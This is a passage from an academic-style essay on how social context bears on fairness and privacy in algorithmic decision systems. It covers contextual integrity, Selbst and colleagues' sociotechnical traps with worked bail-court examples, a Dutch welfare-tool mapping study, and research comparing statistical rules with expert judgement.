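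There are two kinds of norm. A positive norm P says that a transmission may take place if some condition holds, and a negative norm N says that it may take place only if some condition holds. A transmission is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it:

(P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and N₁ and N₂ and … and Nₙ

For example, the US health privacy law HIPAA has a positive norm that lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment, and a negative norm that requires the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A hospital that sends such notes to another clinic for treatment satisfies the positive norm, but it violates the negative one unless it has authorisation or an exception applies. Other clauses concern the future. A hospital may list a patient in a coma in its directory without offering a chance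 to object, but it must offer one once this becomes practicable, so a program can't tell when the patient is listed whether the hospital will comply.

Datta and colleagues report a complete formalisation of HIPAA's Privacy Rule and of a US law on financial information. This is good evidence that context-dependent norms can be precise enough for a computer. But legislators had already written these norms down, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu stress that laws and privacy norms differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy.

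Some conditions are also hard to check automatically even after someone has written them down. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but a log of messages doesn't show whether anyone suspected one. Datta and colleagues' auditing program checks as much as it can and leaves the rest, including many questions about purposes and beliefs, to human auditors.

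The largest omission is the last step of Nissenbaum's procedure. The logic can determine that a flow breaks a norm, but not whether the norm should be kept. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, the web page of a project to extend the formal models, gives the example of a classroom discussion board that blocks messages conflicting with educational norms. If those norms change, perhaps because of online courses, the board has to adapt somehow. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, report progress from the same project on how a context's purpose makes its norms legitimate. They also found that more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

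### Whether existing norms deserve protection

Nissenbaum's procedure favors existing norms by default, because she thinks they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests. She anticipates the objection that norms often survive because they suit the powerful, and hopes the evaluation at the end of the procedure will expose such cases. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, doubts this, because the evaluation starts only once something has broken a norm. If a school has always punished poorer pupils more harshly, software that helps it punish them faster might break no norm and so never be evaluated.

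Nissenbaum had already reduced this problem in 2019 by allowing an analyst to map the information flows and then consider interests, values and purposes directly, without comparing the flows to an older practice. An analyst who is suspicious of the discipline office can therefore examine it, but can no longer use the theory to identify which practices need examining.

O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, extends the theory beyond privacy and defends its conservatism by appealing to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people should be careful about removing something if they don't know why it is there. Van de Poel has some sympathy for this but points out that changing norms too slowly can also be dangerous, as with climate change. The presumption in favour of existing norms seems most defensible when a norm protects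 the weaker party, as the confidentiality of counselling does, and is much harder to defend when the stronger party wrote the norm.

Gradual change is a more serious difficulty. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that a company can get almost any practice accepted by introducing it in small steps. The tutoring company might report attendance in its first year, an "engagement score" in its second and signs of low mood in its third. By then pupils would expect such reports, so there would be no breach to detect. Nissenbaum has acknowledged that the theory seems to offer no protection against such shifts.

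Diamantis adds that if courts adopted the theory, their mistakes would not even out. If a company wrongly loses, it can change its practice slightly and try again, but if it wrongly wins, people get used to the practice and it becomes the new norm. Diamantis concedes that every rival theory may be worse. Still, a fixed standard such as consent gives a judge something to return to after expectations have changed.

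### Overlapping spheres and disputed purposes

A school counsellor works in education and, arguably, in health care. A teacher may need to know why a pupil has stopped working, while a therapist would normally keep the reason private. Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, explains that each role in the 2006 logic belongs to only one context. A modeller could give the counsellor two roles, but someone would then have to decide which one she was in when Joel spoke to her. Van de Poel raises the same problem for social media, which mix friendship, work and public debate so thoroughly that people don't know which norms to apply. Nissenbaum would resolve conflicts between contexts case by case and accepts that some may be intractable, which gives a designer little guidance.

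A new technology may have no established context. Nissenbaum compared web searches to research in a library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should keep queries confidential too. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that newspapers and television are also public sources of knowledge, and that a comparison with them would start from norms of open access and might find no breach. Prégent also finds the library comparison inconsistent with the theory, since norms are supposed to get their authority from the context that shaped them. Diamantis notes that libraries ask for identification before lending, so the analogy might entitle Google to ask for a driving licence before each search.

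A defender can reply that the final evaluation doesn't depend on the comparison and would catch a harmful practice anyway. Prégent answers that a practice which matches a badly chosen precedent never reaches the final evaluation. This is a good objection to the original procedure, but a weaker one to the version that needs no precedent. Finally, Prégent argues that some technologies change a context's values as well as its norms, so for a while there is no settled standard for evaluating those technologies. This seems right about extreme cases, but a tutoring system in a school is probably not one of them, because people still broadly agree that pupils should learn.

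They agree less about what else a school is for, and this disagreement affects the most important part of the theory. Nissenbaum accepts that purposes are often the most contested feature of a context. For instance, she names curing illness and relieving suffering as aims of American health care, but Prégent thinks one could equally argue that its dominant values are those of a market, such as getting drugs on sale quickly. In Joel's school, the head of discipline may see good order as one purpose of education and the counsellor's notes as a useful way to achieve it.

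The analysis can still help with this kind of disagreement. If the head of discipline also wants pupils to learn, the two sides can look for evidence on whether pupils avoid a counsellor who reports them. Institutions can also decide what they are for, as Wisconsin did when it let courts consider protecting the community when setting bail for people charged with violent crimes. But the theory doesn't determine who has the authority to decide. If nobody at the school decides, the tutoring company may end up doing so when it chooses which staff can open Joel's file.

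## Context as the institution around the model

Whether the head of discipline can open Joel's file depends on passwords, job descriptions and the habits of the staff, and has little to do with how well the tutoring software predicts which exercises Joel will find hard. According to the third view of social context, surroundings like these matter most, and nobody can tell whether a system treats people fairly without examining the institution around it.

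Selbst and colleagues gave this view its best-known form in 2019, when they criticised their own field, fair machine learning. Computer science students learn early to treat a program as a black box, defined completely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Researchers then looked for fairness as a property of the box. Selbst and colleagues consider this a category error, because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, and a model, such as a risk score, is only one part of such a system and can't be fair or unfair on its own.

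### Three frames

Every designer draws an abstraction boundary, a line between what they model and what they leave out. Selbst and colleagues describe three places to draw it, which they call frames.

In the algorithmic frame, the designer takes the inputs and labels as given and asks how well the model predicts the labels of new cases from the same source. For the PSA, that means asking whether people with high failure-to-appear scores miss court more often. Nobody can define fairness within this frame, because the only goal is to match the labels.

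The data frame includes the inputs and labels, so the designer can question them too. The designer might find that the court recorded one group's absences more diligently than another's, or that the tool recommends detention for one group far more often. Much of the research on fair machine learning uses this frame. Some researchers remove bias from the training data, and others add a fairness condition to the goal that the model optimises.

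The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output. In this frame, the system's outcome is whether the defendant goes home without paying, goes home on bail or stays in jail, rather than the score. A claim that the system is fair has to be true of that outcome.

### Equal recommendations, unequal detentions

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness should hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a risk tool with a guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the difference in treatment between racial groups will not exceed some percentage. The guarantee depends on judges following the tool's recommendations, but some judges defer to it too readily, some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for one group than for another.

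In a hypothetical court, 100 people from each of two groups come before the same judge. The tool recommends detaining 30 people in each group. The judge releases half of those 30 in group A but only a fifth in group B. The judge also detains 10% of the people in group A whom the tool would release, and 20% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 30 | 30 |
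| Judge detains, out of these | 15 | 24 |
| Tool recommends release | 70 | 70 |
| Judge detains, out of these | 7 | 14 |
| Total in detention | 22 | 38 |

The tool treats the groups identically, but group B still ends up with 16 more people in jail per hundred. Similarly, Albright (2024) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending lenient bail in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges can also do good by departing from a tool's recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on a Virginia tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, which they often did not.

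A designer who stays in the data frame can't detect the 16-point gap. One who includes the judge can calculate it. If the tool recommends detaining r people out of 100, and the judge's habits stay the same, the number in detention is:

Group A: 0.5r + 0.1(100 − r) = 10 + 0.4r

Group B: 0.8r + 0.2(100 − r) = 20 + 0.6r

If the tool recommended detaining no one, the judge would still detain 10 people in group A and 20 in group B. The tool could equalize the totals by recommending detention for 40 people in group A and 10 in group B, which would put 26 from each in jail. So equal recommendations are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal detentions. Few people would accept the unequal recommendations, though, since the tool would have to treat people with the same risk differently, and anyone who looked only at its recommendations would think it grossly biased against group A.

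Such a gap can also arise without a biased human. The guide *Science and Technology Studies* points out that a system of components that each seem fair may be unfair as a whole. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who pass two automatic filters. Two groups of 100 people apply, and each filter passes 50 people from each group. If the same 50 people pass both filters in one group, but only 25 people pass both in the other, the second group gets half as many interviews, even though each filter passes both groups at the same rate.

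As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose what the sociologist John Law called heterogeneous engineering. The engineer plans at the same time for what people will do and what the machine will do, taking account of incentives, procedures and regulations. A mobile phone, for example, can't make a call without masts, chargers, a network company and a regulator. Engineers should therefore find out how judges respond to a score before promising anything about racial disparities, though this doesn't mean they can design a judge's decisions.

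### Whether a model can be unfair by itself

The example of the imaginary court shows that fairness in the recommendations may not carry over to the detentions. This is a weaker claim than the one about a category error, because the recommendations themselves could still be unfair.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives, and that predictions have no such effects until someone acts on them. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about whether algorithms can be made fair is misdirected, because algorithms' statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

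On the other side, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a conference handout, proposes a standard for the model itself, called predictive justice, that is distinct from the justice of outcomes and procedures. The handout makes engineers responsible for meeting this standard and advises them to be wary of technocratic attempts to build a just society. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, likewise proposes replacing the single problem of algorithmic fairness with two, one about predictions and one about how an institution allocates benefits and burdens.

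This division seems right. Some properties belong only to the whole institution, but a tool can have faults of its own. If it misjudges group B twice as often as group A because nobody bothered to collect good data on group B, the tool is faulty even if a careful judge catches every mistake. The practical warning doesn't depend on the charge of category error, though, because a court that has bought a well-made tool still doesn't know whether its detentions are fair.

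### Moving a tool to another court

Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse because the same classification method can predict reoffending, loan defaults or poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues found that fairness researchers had kept this preference for portable tools. One well-regarded paper describes a wrapper meant to make any classifier's output fair, whatever the classifier is for.

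Methods like this depend on assumptions about the world. Some assume the data are close enough to the facts that matter. Others assume the groups are broadly similar with respect to the task, so a difference between them in the data probably reflects an error. Either assumption may hold in one setting and fail in another. For instance, if a court issues warrants more readily against one group, its records of missed hearings are a poor guide to who fled. The portability trap is the failure to notice that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another.

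The trap can apply even when a tool moves only a few miles. Suppose the designer adjusts the recommendations to 40 for group A and 10 for group B to suit the first judge, and a neighbouring court then buys the tool. The judge there detains 80% of the people the tool recommends detaining and 20% of the rest, whichever group they belong to. With the original recommendations, this court would have detained 38 people from each group. With the adjusted ones, it detains 44 from group A and 26 from group B. The adjustment that closed the gap in the first court therefore creates an 18-point gap in the second. Reweighting the first court's cases to match the second court's defendants wouldn't help, because the defendants in the two courts may be exactly alike.

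Selbst and colleagues conclude that the better a designer fits a system to one social context, the less portable it becomes. To deal with this, they borrow the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's idea of a user script, the set of actions that designers expect of the people around a technology. Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that engineers had developed in France and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had considered differences in electrical standards but not how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

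The practical remedy is to write the script down, so that a buyer knows which uses the designer intended and what the tool can't do. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to the buyer. A court that reads "suitable where judges follow most recommendations" still has to find out whether its own judges do so. Describing the setting to a language model doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can know how the staff will react to the model's advice until they receive it.

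### Putting fairness into a formula

The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of an idea like fairness. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score shows one difficulty with this belief, because both sides' claims can be true at once. ProPublica's journalists objected that the score's error rates differed between groups, and its developer replied that the score was equally accurate for each group.

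Suppose that 20 out of 100 people in group A would miss court if released, and 40 out of 100 in group B. A tool flags 30 people in group A, of whom 15 would miss court, and 60 people in group B, of whom 30 would. In both groups, half of the people flagged would miss court, and the tool catches three-quarters of those who would. But among the people who would have come back, it wrongly flags 15 out of 80 in group A, or 19%, and 30 out of 60 in group B, or 50%. Someone in group B who intends to appear has good reason to complain, though the company can still defend the tool on the grounds that its flags are equally accurate in both groups.

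Selbst and colleagues argue that the social context has to determine which of these measures should count, since mathematics can't. When software screens job applications, a wrongly rejected candidate loses the chance at the job, while a wrongly accepted one gives the employer a little extra work at the interview. In criminal justice, a false alarm can keep someone in jail, so equal rates of false alarms might matter most.

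They also doubt that any formula would be adequate, partly because much of fairness is procedural. It is illegal to fire someone because of their race but may be legal to fire the same person for another reason, even though the outcome is the same. Researchers have turned a US guideline on hiring into a measure of bias, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. However, comparing rates against the 80% figure is only the first step in the legal argument. The employer can answer that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less.

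Fairness is also contextual, because people draw distinctions between one another all the time and only their culture determines which ones are wrong. It is contestable too, because voters, courts and campaigners keep changing what it requires. A designer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in the dispute over what fairness means, possibly without telling anyone.

The remedy here comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies settle into their final form. During an early period of "interpretive flexibility", different social groups want the technology to solve different problems and disagree about what counts as success. Eventually one version wins and the argument ends. This may happen because someone has found the best solution, but also because powerful companies push their own version through or because people redefine the problem to fit the solution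 they already have. Selbst and colleagues worry that computer scientists will redefine the problem of fairness this way, by agreeing among themselves that a system is fair once it contains a mathematical model of fairness. They would rather keep the question open until designers have considered the concerns of groups with little voice, such as defendants.

A busy bail court can't leave the definition open for long, because any printout has to use some threshold. Pinch and Bijker's theory describes how a definition wins but not which one should win. The court would do better to combine an interpretable model with a formal opportunity for the defence lawyer to challenge the score, on the grounds that the data are wrong or the client's situation is unusual. This restores some of the procedure without settling the philosophical argument first.

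### How a tool changes the court

The ripple effect trap is the failure to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. Without a risk tool, a judge might estimate a defendant's risk from what a probation officer has observed. With one, the judge sees a calculated score before deciding. Selbst and colleagues suggest that judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on their work, and that either reaction may change after a year of seeing scores every day.

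Judges can respond differently to the same scores when the institution around them changes. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature began recommending release without money bail for defendants with low and moderate scores, and judges became more lenient with them, although they had already been receiving the same predictions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports Albright's explanation that the legislature now took some of the blame when a release went wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude, however, that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and they found no evidence of over-reliance.

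A tool can also change an institution's priorities. At sentencing, judges use risk scores to identify people who might be dangerous if released. Confining dangerous people is only one of at least seven accepted reasons for punishment, which include rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. If only one of these reasons comes with a number, judges may give it more weight than they otherwise would, even if the law hasn't changed.

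Selbst and colleagues think designers can anticipate some of this because social scientists have documented several common patterns. In one, which the computer scientist Rob Kling called reinforcement politics, groups use a new technology to strengthen their own position. The sociologist Steve Barley watched CT scanners arrive at two otherwise identical hospitals, where the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who would run them and interpret the results.

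Another pattern is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants, among other things, how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants can easily tell which answer is safest, and if they give it whether or not it is true, a model that assumes honest answers will go wrong. New groups may also take over a tool for their own purposes. After a local election, for example, new officials could use a score to keep the jails full, even though their predecessors had adopted it to empty them.

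The remedies are to ask "what if" questions during design and to run a pilot study before full use. Knowing the patterns helps, but it has limits. A designer who knew Barley's research would expect a quarrel over the scanner but would not know who would win it.

### How far to widen the boundary

One objection is that there is no natural place to draw the boundary. To understand the detentions, a designer has to include the judge. But the judge responds to prosecutors and perhaps to voters, the prosecutors depend on which arrests the police make, and a defendant's attendance may depend on the rules of a homeless shelter. If a model has to include all of this, nobody will finish one, and abstraction no longer serves a purpose.

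Selbst and colleagues accept that designing for every social circumstance is impossible. They argue that a designer who draws the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation or a legal requirement, will get better results and keep the problem manageable. They add that designers should state which parts of the system they examined, so that others know how far a guarantee of fairness extends.

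This is good encouragement, but it is overstated. The same paper's discussion of when not to build a tool says that where designers know too little about a context, approximations are "as likely to make things worse as better". Adding one social element to a model is such an approximation.

This approach might fail if the designer adds the wrong social element, as the imaginary court can show. Suppose the court has two judges, and neither treats the groups differently. The first detains 50% of the people the tool recommends detaining and 10% of the others, while the second detains 80% and 20%. If everyone in group A lives in the first judge's district and everyone in group B in the second's, the totals are again 22 and 38. A designer who adds "the judge" as the social element and checks each judge for bias will find none, because the gap comes from which judge hears which cases. Albright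 found that the racial gap in Kentucky came mainly from differences of this sort, because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendations.

The reply is much stronger if widening the boundary means measuring more rather than modelling more. Anyone who counts detentions instead of recommendations will find the 16-point gap in both versions of the court, without a theory of how judges think. Adjusting the tool to offset the judges' expected behaviour does need such a theory, and the judges may behave differently once they notice the adjustment. Measurement also requires figures from before the court bought the tool. If the court had detained 20 people from group A and 45 from group B at that time, the gap has shrunk from 25 points to 16, and a critic who saw only the later figures would blame the tool for the gap without knowing that it had narrowed.

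A plan can also include several social elements and still omit important ones. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) divide the sociotechnical frame into an operational frame (the person using the tool and the information they get), an organisational frame (procedures such as training and complaints) and an institutional frame (laws and unwritten norms). They then examine the documents in which the Dutch public employment service invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers with work.

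The documents allowed caseworkers to send the supplier feedback on poor matches. But it was unclear whether caseworkers would learn why the system had suggested a match, and their feedback might not be very useful if they did not. The documents covered security and privacy at length, but they set no minimum standard of performance, described no way for jobseekers to complain, and did not mention discrimination law. Nobody had built the system yet, so these omissions had not harmed anyone, and the employment service may well have had a complaints office already. But a supplier could have met every requirement and still delivered a system that worked badly for some groups.

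De Troya and colleagues conclude that the boundary reflects who has the power to draw it, and they leave the right degree of abstraction to further research. If there is no correct place to draw the boundary, the objection changes somewhat, because it becomes more important to know who drew it and whether anyone else could have challenged it.

### Mapping a welfare tool in a Dutch city

One way to let others object is to have them draw the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried this in a Dutch city that publishes a register of its algorithms. They chose Avola from the 18 systems the register listed as in use. Avola applies the written rules on welfare benefits to a claimant's details and doesn't learn from data. A caseworker then decides whether the person is eligible.

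The researchers used a method from safety engineering, a field that developed around industries such as aviation and energy. The analyst names a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of benefits, and maps who controls what and what information comes back to them. The analyst then identifies actions that could go wrong and how they might lead to the loss. Usually only insiders and experts take part, but this study involved four municipal employees, two staff members of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city), and two people from civil society organisations.

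Six of the eight drew maps, the municipal staff in one workshop and the outsiders in another. Each participant got a large printed first draft that the researchers had based mainly on the register. Participants annotated their drafts alone for 40 minutes, using 11 questions as a guide, then continued for another 40 minutes while comparing notes with the others.

What people added depended heavily on where they worked. The two municipal employees added political actors, such as the aldermen who commission both Avola and the register and who rely on staff reports when they approve a system. The civil society participants added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added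 the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that could help a claimant, but one of them said the city's data about a person might be out of date.

The researchers built a scenario around that last point. Avola applies the law correctly to an old record, the caseworker trusts the result because the software only carries out the law, and the city refuses someone who is entitled to benefits. Any complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city didn't track Avola's error rate, so a mistake that affected many people could look like a series of unrelated complaints. The city answered the risk assessment form's question about errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

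This failure is plausible, and the register alone would not have revealed it. However, the researchers did not find that it had happened, and they had no evidence that the map improved the city's decisions. Some of the extra detail also came from the risk assessment, which the city had shown the researchers but not published. The study therefore supports mapping as a way to find questions that a designer would miss, but it does not show that mapping makes a system safer.

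The participants did not agree that a map was the right way to look at the problem. One member of the ombudsman's staff said their work concerned the human interest and thinking in systems was "a completely different way of thinking". Another said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the whole sheet. They cared more about what happened to the claimant than about how the parts fitted together, so a bigger map would not have satisfied them.

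The workshops also did not settle who draws the final boundary. The researchers made the first draft, merged the six maps into one and carried out the safety analysis. They left out Avola's developers because the study was mainly about the register. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part either, so the map's one human connection came from people on neither side of it.

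## The case for rules that leave context out

The fourth view of social context is that institutions should make some decisions under fixed rules that deliberately leave it out. The main support for this view comes from psychologists, who have compared experts with formulas for about a century and found that the formula usually does at least as well. Most people would expect the expert to do better, for example that a caseworker who has met a benefit claimant would judge the case better than a formula that has only the file.

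The classic work is the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl called a prediction "clinical" if an expert of any kind made it by weighing the facts of a case in their head. A statistical rule predicts what a person will do from how often similar people did it in the past.

### Meehl's question

Many psychologists of the time thought such rules were a mistake in principle. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport argued that this one either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments like this by saying that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn anything from their earlier patients either, and clinical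 experience would be as useless as statistics.

Meehl ended up closer to Hill, but he asked a narrow question. He considered only predictions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and the expert and the rule had to receive the same information. That information could include an expert's own observations. If a psychologist notes that a patient seems agitated, a formula can count the note like any other fact. So Meehl's rules leave out only unrecorded context and the expert's freedom to decide case by case how much each fact matters.

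The earliest study Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and whether a man had ever held a job, then gave each man one point for every favourable factor and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

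Burgess also compared the method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. The first psychiatrist was right in 85% of predictions that a man would succeed on parole and 30% of predictions that he would fail. For the second, the figures were 80% and 51%. A rule that simply added up a man's points and predicted success if he had at least ten scored 86% and 51%, about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. The rule also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

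### What the comparisons found

Meehl's book reviewed about 20 studies. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found the rules about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. As Recht summarises their results, the rules were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two methods were close in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a later analysis of 48 comparisons by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and others, the rules did better in 52% and the experts in 10%.

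Hiring and university admissions are a harder test for rules, because the experts often know the organisation well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) analysed 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured how closely predictions correlated with later results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

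| Later result | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In many of these studies the experts had more information than the formula and still did worse. But in one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted later achievement considerably better than the formula did. The strictest statistical correction also removed the formula's advantage for two of the five results, though it never put the experts ahead.

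For criminal justice, the most recent evidence comes from Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. They included only studies that directly compared a risk tool with people's unaided judgement, and found 31, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools were significantly better at predicting violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

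When a rule and an expert are equally accurate, the rule is usually still the better choice because a formula costs less than an expert's time. But the rule's advantage in accuracy is modest in many fields, and it doesn't mean that experts know little. Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at collecting information and much worse at combining it.

### Why a consistent rule can beat a better-informed judge

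Suppose 200 defendants are waiting for a hearing. Half have missed court before, and 70 of these 100 will miss it again. Of the other 100, 30 will miss it. A rule predicts that everyone who has missed court before will miss it again and everyone else will appear. It is right about 70 people in each half, or 140 in all.

The judge also knows who has arranged a lift to court, which is useful. Among the people with an earlier absence, 20 have arranged a lift this time, and 15 of them will appear. The rule predicts that none of the 20 will appear, so it is right about five of them. A judge who predicts that all 20 will appear is right about 15, and by following the rule for everyone else makes 150 correct predictions in total.

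But suppose the judge also reverses one prediction in five because of tiredness or a defendant's irritating manner, neither of which is related to who will appear. Three-quarters of the judge's predictions would otherwise have been right, so the 40 reversals make 30 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong ones correct.

| Who predicts | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The rule | 140 |
| Judge with the extra fact, always consistent | 150 |
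| The same judge, reversing one prediction in ten | 140 |
| The same judge, reversing one prediction in five | 130 |

One stray reversal in ten is enough to cancel the benefit of knowing about the lifts. The judge wouldn't notice this while deciding, because each time the defendant's manner seems like part of the context.

Psychologists describe the same trade-off with the lens model equation, which Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use to compare experts with formulas:

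rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here rₐ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcome. Rₑ is how well the best weighting of the recorded facts predicts the outcome, G is how closely the expert's usual weighting matches that best weighting, and Rₛ is how consistently the expert applies the usual weighting. C is any valid insight the formula leaves out. With G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0.1, the expert's correlation with the outcome is about 0.44. A formula that applies the expert's usual weighting every time has a correlation of G·Rₑ, which is 0.54. To match that, the expert would need a C of about 0.28, and according to Kuncel and colleagues, studies typically find a C of zero or barely above it.

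This leads to the odd prediction that a model of an expert should outperform the expert. Kaufmann and Wittmann checked it across 35 studies and 52 tasks, including bank loans and hail forecasts. The models' correlations with the outcome were 0.07 higher on average, and the models did better in 42 of the tasks. But against experienced professionals the average gain was only 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero in their data. Inconsistency is a good explanation of why experts don't beat formulas by much, but it seems to reduce experienced professionals' accuracy less than students'.

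### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula could miss something decisive. In his example, a statistical table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table. The table doesn't account for broken legs, and adding them wouldn't help with the next unexpected event.

Meehl asked how often experts are right when they say that a case is different, though the example is often taken as support for expert judgment. Over 100 Fridays, a rule that always predicts Glotz will go to the cinema is right 90 times. Suppose that on four of the other ten Fridays he has a visible reason to stay at home, such as a broken leg. An observer who overrides the rule on only those four Fridays is right 94 times. If the observer also overrides it on ten Fridays when Glotz merely looks tired, and he goes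 to the cinema on nine of them, the total falls to 86, four fewer than the rule gets on its own.

Research on the lens model suggests that people see too many exceptions. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from it that an assessor who gives a fact special weight for one applicant will typically be wrong. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from average accuracy, and few of the studies asked experts which cases they considered exceptional. It is still a strong reason to record overrides. A court could let its judges depart from a score, ask for the reason each time, and later check which kinds of reason proved right. If a reason such as "has arranged a lift" keeps proving right, the court can add it to the formula.

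People left in place only to catch rare exceptions may become worse at recognising them. Recht warns that practitioners who defer to software all day may lose their expertise and grow complacent.

Some changes affect everyone at once, as when a court starts sending text reminders. Defenders of judgement often say that experts can adapt to such changes and formulas can't. Kuncel and colleagues reply that job requirements have stayed quite stable and that formulas still work when their weights are moderately wrong. Recht is more worried, because statistical rules often lose accuracy quickly and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades. His worry seems justified when nobody maintains the formula. But an expert who notices that reminders have made old absences less important can lower the weight the formula gives them. Every defendant then benefits from that observation, even if the judge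 is having a bad day.

### A contest scored by averages

Recht accepts the evidence for rules but argues that the comparisons were set up so that rules would win. Everyone agrees beforehand on a short list of outcomes, on machine-readable data, and on average success as the measure of performance. On these terms, the best method is the one with the best average, and finding it is a statistical problem.

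The argument uses a standard result from decision theory. Let x be a set of recorded facts, nₓ the number of people with those facts, N the total number of people, and qₓ the share of the nₓ people for whom the outcome occurs. Everyone with the same facts gets the same prediction p, and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the result is y (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it doesn't). The average penalty is then:

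Average = Σₓ (nₓ/N) · [qₓ·S(p, 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(p, 0)]

The rate qₓ is the only fact about the people in the brackets, so once someone has chosen S, the best prediction depends only on that rate. For the 100 defendants with an earlier absence, the rate is 0.7. If S is the squared error, the best prediction is a 70% risk for each of them. If S counts wrong answers, the best prediction is that all 100 will be absent. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

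This explanation of the studies is a little too strong. The derivation assumes that experts and rules have the same facts, but many of the experts in hiring had extra ones, so it doesn't show that they had to lose. The consistent judge in the earlier example beats the rule by ten predictions. Real experts usually fail to beat it because they are inconsistent, which is an empirical finding about people.

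The best prediction still depends on how errors are measured. Suppose the court decides that wrongly treating someone as a future absentee is three times as bad as failing to foresee an absence. Predicting absence for all 100 defendants now gives a weighted error of 30 × 3 = 90, while predicting that they will all appear gives 70. The second prediction is now better, although nothing about the defendants has changed. This also happens in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mostly to how much suspicion each requires before calling a patient ill. Whether the doctor or the rule is preferable therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

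### Driverless cars

The software in a driverless car is far more complicated than Burgess's table, but the argument for it has the same form. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles.

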